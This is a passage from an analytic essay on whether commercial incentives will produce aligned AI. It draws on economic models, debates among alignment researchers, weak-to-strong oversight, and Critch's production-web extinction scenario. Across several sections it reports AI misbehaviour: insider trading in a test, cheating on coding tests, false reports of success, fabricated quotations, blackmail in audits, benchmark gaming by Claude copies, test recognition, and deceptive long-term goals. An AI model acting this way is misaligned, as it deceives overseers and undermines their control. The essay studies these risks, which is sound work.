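so that b = ψ/[m(X)Π_a] − b₀. The table works this out for an agent with ten units of capacity, ψ = 2 and b₀ = 1. The numbers are invented, and they treat Π_a as given, whereas in the full model it changes with the amount diverted.

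| Share of profits firms expect to keep, m | Profit from the last useful unit, Π_a | Capacity diverted, b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

If ψ were 0.5 or less in the first case, the agent would divert nothing. It would still value the proxy, but it would gain more from useful work, starting with the first unit. Pinter points out that an agent can have a misaligned objective without acting on it. Its owner would see perfect behaviour, which could end as soon as the agent gained less from useful work.

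The third row of the table illustrates what Pinter calls price discipline. When agents everywhere divert more, firms have less useful AI and want fewer workers to go with it. The number of workers is fixed, so wages fall and each remaining unit of useful AI earns more, which makes diversion more expensive for the agents. With the parameters from one of Pinter's examples, halving the amount of useful AI raises Π_a by about 74%, compared with 59% if wages stayed the same. Price discipline limits diversion, but output still falls by about 13%.

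The second row shows an opposing force. More diversion makes a common loss more likely, so firms expect to keep less of their profits. This makes useful work less attractive to the agents, so they divert still more. This feedback depends on the assumption that a common loss reduces profits but not the proxy score. For example, an agent that gets credit for passing a test today keeps that credit even if its firm loses money next month. If the loss reduced both by the same proportion, the feedback would disappear.

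When the feedback is strong, the same economy can settle at very different levels of diversion. Pinter gives an example in which a common loss would destroy 99% of output. The table's figures for the chance of loss and for output follow from the example's parameters.

| Share of capacity diverted | Chance of a common loss | Output before any loss, compared with no diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 99% |
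| 35% | 83% | 92% |
| 87% | 99% | 66% |

The agents in the three cases differ only in what they expect. If they expect little diversion, they expect their firms to keep most of their profits, so useful work is worth doing and they divert little. If they expect a great deal of diversion, useful work looks almost pointless and they divert most of their capacity. The middle case is unstable, because a small change in expectations would move the economy towards one of the others. Pinter proves that only one outcome is possible if the danger is small enough, so these differences arise only when the common risk is serious.

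### Why owners buy too much AI and may check it too little

The fourth premise applies when Pinter lets the owners decide how much AI to install. Each owner knows that its agent will divert some of the capacity and takes the lost profit into account. But because each firm is so small, it treats the chance of a common loss as fixed and ignores the danger its own agent adds for everyone else. It also ignores that when all firms expand together, wages rise and price discipline weakens.

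In one numerical example, each owner installs 1 unit of capacity, though about 0.86 would be best for people overall. Pinter also gives an example with two industries, software and consumer devices, in which one installs too little. More devices make software relatively scarce and therefore valuable, so the software agents return to useful work. Such a case makes it hard to know which industries a government should discourage from using AI, but owners still don't pay for the danger their agents create for others.

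Having one large AI provider run agents for many firms can either increase or reduce the common risk. Pinter tests this with a controller that directs many firms' agents jointly. The controller has a reason to avoid losses that its clients would share, but it also takes into account that diversion lowers wages and so saves them money.

In the part of the model closest to alignment work, owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to earn credit for bad code. Verification reduces ψ, and halving ψ from 2 to 1 in the first row of the earlier table would cut diversion from 3 units to 1. In Pinter's example, owners buy enough verification to reduce ψ by 56%, and the agents still divert 37% of their capacity.

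Pinter finds that it isn't always better for owners to verify more. When every firm verifies more, useful production expands and wages rise, which makes useful AI less profitable and offsets part of the improvement. Without any common risk, owners would buy slightly too much verification. With common risk, more verification also protects other firms, so the result depends on which effect is larger. Moving a little of every firm's spending from AI capacity to verification does reliably help. Diversion and the chance of a common loss both fall, and the firms lose no useful output. No owner does this alone, because most of the benefit would go to others.

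To estimate the size of these effects, Pinter prompted four AI models, three times each, for plausible parameter values in a scenario where 10,000 software firms use AI coding agents for a year. The models' central estimates imply that agents would divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity, with a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of a common loss. Feedback from common risk added at most about an eighth of a percentage point to diversion, and no second, worse outcome was possible.

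These opinions come from the same kind of system they describe, so they are weak evidence. The low rate of diversion is also largely an input, because Pinter asked the AI models how much agents would divert if there were no common risk. Some of the models' more pessimistic scenarios are very different, and two imply chances of a common loss of about 68% and 83%. As a next step, Pinter suggests measuring how much capacity real agents divert.

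Despite the paper's title, its model contains no AI developers, so nobody in it trains a better agent, loses customers to a safer competitor or decides whether to release anything. In it, the owner knows exactly what the agent wants, which removes the difficulty of detecting misalignment, and people always keep some of their income after a loss, which rules out extinction. The model therefore can't show whether competition would lead developers to solve alignment. Pinter mentions competition between AI providers as a subject for future research, since firms that could switch to less misaligned agents would have another way to discipline them. The model does show that firms can pay for all the output their own agents waste and still put too little effort into preventing harm to others.

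### Safety spending by AI providers and their customers

Nikita Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) does include a developer. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. The model lowers each firm's costs but sometimes causes an accident that damages the firm's reputation or leads to a fine. For example, it might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

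Both sides can reduce accidents by paying for more safety training. The provider goes first and trains on n examples. It then bargains with each firm over the price of access, after which the firm can train on k examples of its own and decides how much to sell. In slightly simplified notation, a firm's cost per unit of output is

c₀ + h/N^β, where N = k + n^θ

N is the total amount of effective safety training, h is the cost of accidents when N is 1, and β says how quickly training reduces them. Since θ is less than 1, the provider's general examples help a firm less than its own more relevant ones. The firm chooses k to minimise the sum of its accident losses and its training costs:

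S × h/N^β + λk

where S is how much its profit falls when its cost per unit rises, and λ is the price of an example. This gives N = (βhS/λ)^(1/(1+β)). If β = 1, λ = 1 and S × h = 400, the firm trains until N = 20, at which point one more example costs as much as it saves.

Competition increases S. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take business from its rivals. The firm gains from this but the industry as a whole does not, so firms spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to firms with fairly similar products (a similarity of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), with β = 1.

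| Number of competing firms | Safety training compared with the level that maximises industry profit | Compared with the level that maximises industry profit and consumers' benefit from the products |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% more | 6% less |
| 5 | 91% more | 9% more |

This supports the commercial argument, though the percentages can mislead. Adding competitors also reduces each firm's sales and profit, and so the amount it can gain by preventing accidents. In this example, each firm does about 20% less safety training when there are five firms than when there are two. The five firms exceed the industry's best level by a larger percentage partly because that level has fallen too. The last column also ignores any harm to consumers that the firms don't pay for, and including it could raise the ideal amount of training.

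The provider has the opposite problem. Its training helps every firm, but it can collect only part of the benefit through its fees. Suppose ten firms each want N = 20, θ is 0.5, and training costs 1 per example for everyone. If the provider trains on n examples, each firm needs √n fewer of its own, so together they save 10√n. After subtracting the provider's cost, the industry gains most when n = 25. But if bargaining gives the provider only half of the saving, it earns 5√n − n, so it does best by training on 6.25 examples, a quarter of the number that would be best for the industry.

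All ten firms would gain by paying the provider to do more, but separate negotiations don't produce that agreement. In this example the final products are still equally safe because each firm makes up the difference at greater expense, but safety suffers if the firms can't do so. Tsoy assumes that every firm can train the model further, but many businesses rent a model they can adjust only a little. Those businesses could not have trained away the faults that researchers found in Mythos 5.

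Tsoy's results apply to fairly small, frequent errors, such as toxic language, bad advice or help with misconduct. The paper explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. It assumes that accidents become steadily rarer as firms add training data, that the extra safety training doesn't make the AI less useful, and that accidents damage firms' reputations or lead to fines. The model therefore assumes much of the fourth premise. Tsoy shows how well incentives can work when companies bear the consequences of failures, but not whether companies bear them when the failures mainly hurt other people. The model also doesn't cover faults that more data of the same kind would not remove.

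Tsoy also considers making the provider liable for accidents. Moving part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the price, because the provider raises its fees to cover it. Adding new liability leads to more safety training if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the extra cost mainly makes the product less profitable, and everyone may spend less on safety. Both results assume that the provider can pay whatever it owes and stay in business, so they don't apply to an accident that would bankrupt it.

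## Whether methods that work on today's products will work on more capable systems

Tsoy's model assumes that accidents become steadily rarer as companies pay for more safety training. The fifth premise of the commercial argument makes a similar assumption about alignment as a whole, that paid work will solve the problem in time. A good deal of paid work has already improved alignment. But the people who did that work could usually read what their models produced and recognise faults, and they may not be able to do so with more capable systems.

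### The repair loop

AI companies improve alignment largely by releasing a model, learning about its faults from users, testers or their own records, and changing the training to reduce those faults in the next version. OpenAI did this quickly when GPT-4o flattered users.

Aviation shows what such a feedback loop needs. In 1954, two Comet airliners broke up in flight within three months. Airlines grounded the Comet and went back to older aircraft. Investigators put a Comet's cabin in a tank of water and varied the pressure inside until the metal cracked from fatigue, and manufacturers built later airliners to resist it. This worked because the crashes were obvious, they left nearly all future passengers alive, and engineers had time to correct the fault before jet travel became common.

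An AI system could fail in ways that its developer cannot find and fix in time. It might make a subtle error in research that nobody is able to check. Its first serious failure might leave nobody able to retrain any system. Or a much more capable successor might come into use while the developer is still looking for the cause of a failure.

### What current models suggest

In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, AI researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2025) argues that intent alignment is "basically happening", though he says he is not fully convinced. In his experience, models have only become better at doing what their developers intend as developers have applied more reinforcement learning. The older worry was that training hard on a proxy would instead give AI aims that people do not share.

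Garriga-Alonso spends much of his case explaining apparent counter-examples. In one well-known test, a model played a trading agent at a financial firm. Colleagues mentioned an unannounced merger, warned of the risk of insider trading, and told the agent that everyone was counting on it, and the agent bought the shares. Garriga-Alonso thinks the model took the messages as a hint from a boss who wanted to be able to deny giving one. The model almost never made such trades when its instructions strongly discouraged them, and almost always did when they strongly encouraged them. He concludes that the model had misjudged what its principal wanted, a mistake that more capable models should make less often.

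He treats jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, as another kind of confusion. The evidence he cites here supports his case less well. Larger models were not consistently harder to trick unless they had explicit safety training, and he calls the overall result "basically a wash". He is more impressed by an experiment in which Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained a lie detector on a model's internal activity and then rewarded the model for passing it. Lies fell from 25% to 5%, and the model did not learn to fool the detector, even though the researchers never updated the detector during training.

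Garriga-Alonso thinks the biggest objection is that today's models may behave well only because they are too weak to take over. He replies that they are also too weak to hide a takeover plan in their written reasoning, and that nobody has ever seen one scheming to take over the world. He expects developers to use each aligned model to help supervise and align the next.

Readers were less sure that the models were honest. One reader shared a conversation in which ChatGPT repeatedly made up quotations from a scanned document it could not read. Garriga-Alonso tried the same request, got a similar result, and conceded that such fabrications might be hard to remove. Later models have related faults. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites developers' own tests on coding tasks that have no honest solution. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time,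 and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

The July 2026 incident only partly fits his explanation. An explicit instruction usually stopped Mythos 5's attack, much as one had stopped the insider trades. But misjudging the principal's wishes doesn't explain why, without that instruction, the model continued an attack that it generally said, when asked, was out of bounds.

### Leike's progress report

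Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, gives the best evidence that developers can keep fixing misbehavior as reinforcement learning increases. In early 2025, he was worried enough about the new models to write an internal memo about them. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on tests of its code, and OpenAI's o3 often lied. In January 2026, he reported in *Alignment is not solved* that the memo's concerns had not held up.

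His main measure is an automated audit. One AI system tries to make the model under test misbehave by putting it in awkward situations, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming people, and another grades the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved twice within six months of 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved at about the same time. Simple remedies were often enough. Agentic misalignment, in which a model turns against people while doing a task, for example by blackmailing them, fell to essentially zero when Anthropic added some suitable examples and prompts to its training.

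Leike knew that models might be recognising the tests. His team found and removed a set of training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognise them. The model then recognised fewer tests and misbehaved less. He concludes that recognition had some effect on the scores but that real progress had a far larger one.

Six months after Leike's post, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders. The repairs had worked on the situations in the audit, but a more capable model then showed a different fault on longer, harder tasks. Anthropic's next models had much less of that fault too, which an optimist can fairly count as another success. But the harm in July was small enough that Anthropic could still reduce the fault afterwards.

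Leike thinks the question is still open despite these successes. He describes present work as alignment "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what models do. Once they can't, he expects the work to feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. He calls this the hard problem of alignment and says it remains unsolved.

### Is alignment just good engineering?

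The blogger Nicholas Decker thinks there may be no separate hard problem of alignment. In *AI Alignment is the Default* (July 2026), he criticises AI 2040, a proposal to pause AI development at a high level of capability, use the AI to research alignment, and only then continue. He argues that alignment research is simply capabilities research, the patching of particular faults, and that nobody will discover anything deep without working on the systems themselves.

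He compares making AI safe to aviation safety. Engineers have no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. When they find metal fatigue in an engine, they start inspecting engines, and they also test and monitor aircraft before anything goes wrong. Nobody works on keeping flying saucers in the air, but he expects that if somebody invents one, engineers will make it safe by the same methods. He says people who worried about AI in the 2000s imagined a hand-written program and failed to anticipate machine learning. He sees no fundamental difference between training an AI system to write code that solves a problem and training it not to kill everyone.

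If Decker is right, the fifth premise nearly follows from the first, because a company that improves its product is already doing alignment research, such as RLHF. He is right that researchers learn from real systems. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that telling a model during training that cheating was acceptable stopped it from misbehaving elsewhere, a result that would have been hard to predict from theory alone.

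But researchers can work with a system without selling it. A commenter on Decker's post points out that researchers under AI 2040 would work on highly capable systems during the pause. The commenter also objects that training a model to answer honestly might give it honest aims or might only teach it which answers its developers expect, and that the two outcomes would look the same. The comparison with aviation is weakest here. Engineers can bend a wing until it snaps and trust the result, because a wing doesn't behave differently in a test rig as a model might.

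Decker also expects AI systems to monitor one another, and compares this to a dictatorship that could see into its citizens' minds. Such monitoring would be a powerful safeguard, but interpretability methods can't yet read a system's internal reasoning reliably, and a monitor may be less capable than the system it watches.

### The difficulties that have not arrived yet

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) agrees with the optimists that most current language models are pretty well aligned, and he expects developers to cope with faults they can easily detect. He uses a scale by his colleague Chris Olah, on which alignment might be as hard as building a steam engine, as hard as the Apollo programme, or harder still. We would expect developers to fix easily detected faults at either of the first two levels, so their success doesn't show which one we are at.

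Aligning more capable systems might be hard partly because people will have to oversee systems smarter than they are. Today a person can read a record of what a model did, decide whether it was acceptable, and train the model on that decision. If the model designs a drug by a method no chemist understands, a reviewer's approval no longer shows that the work is sound, and training on such approvals may only make the work look better.

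The other reason concerns why a model behaves well. Developers want it to behave well for reasons that will still apply where nobody can check its behavior. In early 2024, Hubinger listed three ways this could go wrong, and returned to them nearly two years later.

| How a model could become misaligned | Chance of catastrophe he gave in 2024 | His view in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone produces misaligned aims | 5–10% | Less likely, now 1–5% |
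| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned persona, a character the model has learned to play | 10–15% | Developers have met only easily detected versions |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks produces an agent with long-term aims of its own | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and developers have hardly met it |

The third route starts with training on tasks such as running a company for a year. Money, influence and staying in operation help with almost any such task, so training that rewards success also rewards seeking them. Hubinger expects that enough of this training will turn a model into a coherent agent that pursues long-term goals. If those goals differ from its developer's, the agent does best by behaving well during training, since bad behaviour would lead the developer to change them. Its results look excellent, so rewards based on results no longer correct its goals,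 which can drift in any direction.

Each step is uncertain, by Hubinger's own estimates. But this route is a particular problem for the commercial argument, because customers would pay a great deal for an AI system that could run a business. Developers would therefore have a commercial incentive to do both alignment work and the kind of training most likely to undo it.

Hubinger also answers Garriga-Alonso's point that nobody has seen a model plotting. The misaligned personas developers have found so far have been obvious from the models' written reasoning. He expects more capable models to play subtler personas convincingly, and models are already getting better at recognising tests. Developers would then be unable to tell after training whether it had worked, so they would need a method they could trust in advance, which he calls "one-shotting" alignment. He suggests developing such methods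 on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned so that they know what the training has to remove.

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) takes a position between the two camps, reporting that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not fast enough to match the rising stakes. This matters for the fifth premise because a company can make every model more aligned than the last and still fall further behind what the world needs.

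### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

Researchers can study part of the oversight problem now by letting a weak model stand in for people and a stronger one for a future system. The weak model labels a set of examples, with some mistakes, and the researchers train the strong model on those labels. They measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR),

PGR = (s − w)/(c − w)

where w is the weak teacher's accuracy, s is the accuracy of the strong student it trained, and c is the accuracy the student reaches when trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap.

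A student can beat its teacher because it often already has the relevant knowledge, and the labels only need to bring it out. The correct rule is still the easiest pattern to find in the labels if the teacher's mistakes are scattered, but if the teacher makes the same mistake consistently, the student may learn it.

In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on this problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The teacher was an Alibaba model with half a billion parameters, and the student was another with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results on a forum. They reached 0.97 after 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

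Wen and colleagues found most of these methods simple and intuitive but a few alien. One of the alien methods compared each of the teacher's labels with the student's internal representations of the examples, trained on only the half that fitted best, and reached 0.75.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also worked on other tasks, with a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best scored 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, it gained half a point, within the margin of error. They tried only one idea and a simple way of scoring, so this is weak evidence that the methods can't scale up, but it shows that success with small models doesn't guarantee success with a product.

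The copies of Claude also cheated. In the mathematics task, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge and read off the result. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

They could do this, and compute the PGR at all, because they knew the correct answers. The copies of Claude could submit as many attempts as they liked to a server that scored each one against those answers. There would be no such server for a system whose work people can't judge. People's mistakes about such work may also be consistent rather than random, which is the harder case.

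Weak models may be less effective at teaching strong ones when the gap between them is large. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger improvements when a 7-billion-parameter model taught another of the same size than when a 1.5-billion-parameter model taught a 7-billion-parameter one. If that holds more widely, developers should increase capability in small steps. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) found that having the weak model criticise the strong model's answers, instead of labelling them, improved the strong model both during training and afterwards. People can often find a flaw in an argument they could not have written, so criticism may remain useful for longer than grading as models improve.

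### Letting AI do the alignment research

If AI can do alignment research, companies may not have to solve the hard problem themselves. OpenAI made this its official plan in July 2023. Its Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, aimed to build a trustworthy automated researcher about as capable as a human and use it to align superintelligence within four years. Leike explained the plan on AXRP's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

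Leike still favours the plan. He thinks people need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. They can check its work because they specialise in alignment research themselves, and the model could work out how to align superintelligence if people could in principle do so. By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and reading most of the records of other models' behaviour. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep these tools.

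In August, Anthropic reported that it had assigned Claude to train models on its own to reduce common alignment failures such as deception and flattery, and had measured progress with public benchmarks. Claude's best method against deception outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

The obvious objection is that the plan is circular, since a misaligned automated researcher might sabotage the alignment work. Hubinger thinks the plan is very good but says developers have to align the automated researcher first, which could require solving some of the hard parts of alignment themselves. Whether it does depends on whether models become good enough to help before they become too capable to check. Developers can also get useful work out of a misaligned researcher by monitoring it and restricting its access. So the plan isn't entirely circular,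 but it can work only within a fairly narrow range of model abilities.

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that the plan could fail even if the AI researcher has no hidden aims. The research has to end in a judgement about whether the next model is safe, and nobody can test that judgement directly without taking the risk. The judgement rests on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, and experts disagree about how to interpret it. An AI researcher that learned from people's approval will make mistakes mainly where people don't notice them. In most sciences, researchers correct such mistakes when a later experiment fails, but here that experiment could be the release of a misaligned system.

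They also worry about combining pieces of evidence that share a weakness. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the next model is secretly misaligned, and each of ten research papers reports a result that is twice as likely if the model is not misaligned. If the papers are independent, together they lower the chance of misalignment to about 0.1%. But if they all rely on one theory of how models behave, and there is a 20% chance that this theory is wrong and the papers are uninformative, the chance of misalignment is about 10%. Thousands of copies of one model share far more assumptions than human researchers do.

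Leike replies that much of alignment research can be measured, and that models can make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas and repeating the promising experiments. The results with weak teachers support him. But Wen and colleagues conclude from the same results that the bottleneck will move to designing good evaluations, and AI is still poor at that. METR recently asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Leike also concedes that his team made little progress in 2025 on training models for hard tasks without clear answers, although it spent much of the year trying.

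### How much time a repair has

METR measures progress by a model's 50% time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is expected to complete half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase per year. The best public models had reached 27 hours.

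If a repair takes T months, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(T/3.6) in the meantime. The table applies this formula to three delays from earlier cases.

| Event | Delay | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws the flattering GPT-4o | 5 days | 3% |
| Anthropic notices the false murder tip | 72 days | 58% |
| Anthropic finds the January hacking incident | About 7 months | 285% |

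GPT-4o's flattery was obvious to millions of users, and models advanced very little before it was fixed. The other two faults were harder to see, and the table includes only the time Anthropic took to notice them. By August, models could handle tasks nearly four times as long as in January, so lessons from the January incident would have applied to a noticeably weaker generation of models.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons seems robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were less certain, and could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

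It is more doubtful that the rate describes ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on real work inside the companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart predicts. Slower growth would give companies more time to fix each fault.

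AI may also speed up the repairs, since it already does much of the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks AI's own contribution probably explains most of the increase, though both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. Faster capabilities progress would do less harm if alignment research sped up equally. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that capabilities research has quick, clear measures of success, which automated researchers need, while alignment research often lacks them.

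### What would change minds

Both sides expect companies to keep fixing faults people can see. Their arguments lead to different predictions about faults people can't see, and researchers could test some of these predictions.

| Test | If the optimists are right | If the doubters are right |
|---|---|---|
| Developers train models on long real-world tasks, such as running a business | Models keep getting better at following their principal's intent | Models increasingly seek money, access or influence their principal did not want them to have |
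| Researchers compare models' internal activity with their written reasoning | Bad aims usually show up in the reasoning | Researchers find aims that the reasoning leaves out |
| The gap between weak teacher and strong student widens | The student still recovers most of the gap, including in commercial models | Recovery falls as the gap grows |
| Researchers hide known errors in AI-written safety research | Reviewers with AI assistance find nearly all of them | Important errors survive careful review |

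Bowkis and colleagues propose the last of these as a research project. Early evidence on the third slightly favours the doubters, because a wider gap reduced the benefit in one study and a leading method did not measurably improve Sonnet 4.

The first test bears most directly on commercial incentives, and companies will run it without being asked. A bad result would be informative, but a good one would be hard to interpret, because an agent of the kind Hubinger fears would also behave well while its developer was watching. Model organisms avoid this difficulty because researchers know from the start what is wrong with them. If researchers planted a hidden aim in a capable model, and ordinary training methods reliably removed it without relying on knowledge of what it was, the optimists would have evidence they can't get from good behaviour alone.

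Even then, the claim that alignment will be solved by default would need a further argument, because the outcome could still depend on the amount of effort. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks the risk of an existential catastrophe from misalignment depends heavily on how hard people try. He has written that it could fall to 7% with significant investment in safety and the political will for international coordination, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. Companies will pay for the part of that effort that improves their products, but they have much less reason to pay to fix a fault that no customer has seen.

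## What the claim would imply for where researchers should work

Critch bases career advice on the commercial claim. He argues that if companies will make AI systems do what their principals want anyway, a researcher who hopes to prevent human extinction can do more good by working on cooperation among many people and many systems. He aims this advice at people still choosing a field and does not ask established alignment researchers to leave theirs.

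### The steps of the inference

In his November 2020 post, Critch scored research areas out of ten for how neglected they were and how much new work in them would help prevent extinction. These are five of the ten areas.

| Research area | Whom it concerns | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | One person, one system | 1 |
| Interpretability | One person, one system | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning (training programs that interact) | No people, several systems | 2 |
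| Computational social choice | Several people, one system | 7 |
| Accountability (holding people and companies responsible for their AI) | Several people, several systems | 8 |

Critch had three separate reasons for thinking that preference learning, and most other alignment research, would do little to prevent extinction. He expected companies to do the work because it is profitable. He thought progress would let them release powerful systems sooner, leaving governments less time to agree on treaties. He also thought that most of the danger came from interactions among systems and institutions, and that this danger would remain even if every system served its own principal. In 2021 he estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out, and at most about a 3% chance that a single power or system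 would take over the world.

The first two reasons partly weaken each other. If a researcher makes an advance that companies would have made a month later anyway, she brings forward both its benefits and the resulting release by only a month. She can do much harm by speeding up releases only if the work was neglected, and then she could also do much good. Whether the harm or the good is larger depends on how companies set their release thresholds, a question Critch and Christiano never settled.

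The third reason could justify the advice even if alignment were neglected, but only if research can reduce the other risks. Critch scored multi-agent reinforcement learning low, even though it involves many systems, because he expected companies to use it mainly to run fleets of fast-moving machines. He scored interpretability high, although he expected companies to do most of it by 2030, because institutions that can see inside each other's AI should find it easier to make agreements.

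He thinks technical research can help most by showing that companies could meet demands governments might make. A company can dismiss a demand as unrealistic if the necessary method is ten years away, but this is harder once the method exists. A reader who had worked for a medical equipment maker pointed out that regulators already require such companies to document their development and submit to audits, and can keep a product off the market. Governments could ask the same of AI companies without any new technology. The obstacle to that kind of oversight is a lack of political will, so another computer scientist would not add much.

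### Plenty of money but a missing idea

A problem can be well funded and still benefit from one more researcher. Suppose a company wants 10 million records a year read for known faults, and each person can read 10,000. Each added reader helps equally until there are 1,000. But if the company will pay for all 1,000, a volunteer changes nothing, because the company will hire one fewer person.

Now suppose the company employs 1,000 people to work on a fault that nobody knows how to remove. They are all pursuing the same approach, which has a 20% chance of working, and 1,000 more people would barely raise that chance. A researcher with a different idea that has a 1% chance of working raises the chance of a solution from 20% to 20.8%, since her idea matters only in the 80% of cases where the main approach fails. She would add just as much if the company spent ten times more on the main approach.

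Fixing faults that automated audits can find looks more like reading records. Aligning systems whose work nobody can check may be more like the second problem, if Hubinger is right that developers will need a method they can trust in advance. Companies can also pay for unusual ideas, so an employee might have had the researcher's idea a year later. In that case the researcher has saved a year, which could still matter a great deal if capabilities are advancing quickly.

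Someone can also accept most of what Critch says about incentives and still choose to work on alignment. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Critch's post for a newsletter, put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned systems at about 10% if nobody made a special effort to prevent one. His estimate was that low mainly because of companies' existing incentives. But a 10% risk still leaves plenty of alignment work to do, and Shah was much more optimistic than Critch that governments would cope with the other problems. He guessed that technical researchers could do slightly more good in alignment, though he thought their interest in a subject mattered more.

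### The production web

Readers of the 2020 post wanted to know how humanity could die out if individual systems were aligned. Critch answered in 2021 with the story of the "production web". In it, companies that automate their managers outcompete those that don't. The automated companies trade mostly with each other, and new ones appear that can build almost anything with robots. Goods become very cheap. Eventually the boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them, and by then everyone depends on the companies. The companies keep expanding until they use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

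Critch told several versions of the story. Management is automated first in one and engineering first in another, but they all end the same way. He wanted to show that the pressure to produce could lead to this ending whichever companies or systems took each step. Aligning or shutting down one of them would leave the pressure in place.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, replied that the systems in the story are misaligned in the ordinary sense, because they don't serve their owners. Christiano agreed, and asked how the shareholders could end up with nothing if all the machines in a company were trying to benefit them. An aligned chief executive would explain to the board where things were heading. If food ran short, it would work as hard to feed the owners as to power the factories.

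Critch answered that the boards tell their automated executives to stop consulting them. Meetings slow a company down, so each board gives them up to keep pace with the others, even after its executive warns that the executive's decisions will suit the board less well. Every board wishes the others would stop giving up meetings, but they fail to reach an agreement. Because each board has approved every step, Critch called the executives highly, though imperfectly, aligned. Christiano refused to call this kind of drift a slight misalignment.

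They also disagreed about how much it costs to look after people. Critch feared that companies interested only in growth would crowd out the rest. Christiano thought this would happen very slowly. Suppose most owners reinvest 99% of their income, while one reinvests 95% and spends the rest on what people need. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share reinvested, then by the time the others' wealth has grown 10,000 times, hers has grown by a factor of

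10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900

Her wealth relative to theirs has fallen by about 31%. Christiano's rough estimate for such a case was a half. Either way, she is thousands of times richer than before and can easily afford food.

Critch agreed that the long-run disadvantage was tiny but thought even a small one could be decisive early on, while countries were competing. He thought the easiest way for people who cared about human values to keep their influence would be to copy the ruthless companies or invest in them. Those companies would then cooperate with each other better than the countries could. Christiano asked why they would, since an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would do worse than one that sold them, so competition should eliminate companies that gave their methods away. Critch gave no convincing example of such cooperation, and they left the point unresolved.

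Carl Shulman, a co-author of *Racing to the Precipice*, added that governments would step in. The United States, its allies and China have most of the world's wealth and military power, and they regulate companies for reasons far less serious than extinction. Honest AI advisers would tell these countries' leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else. Shulman thought the great powers might still knowingly take enormous risks, but probably wouldn't. He also thought that alignment good enough to rule out lying and murder would remove most of the danger.

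One reader countered that an AI system could be honest and still be bad at predicting wars. It might persuade its government in good faith to make a threat that led to a catastrophe. Shulman replied that a system capable enough to be put in charge of nuclear weapons should also be good at forecasting that risk. The reader was less sure that leaders would judge a system's abilities correctly, since they might assume that a system better than people at most things was also better at forecasting war.

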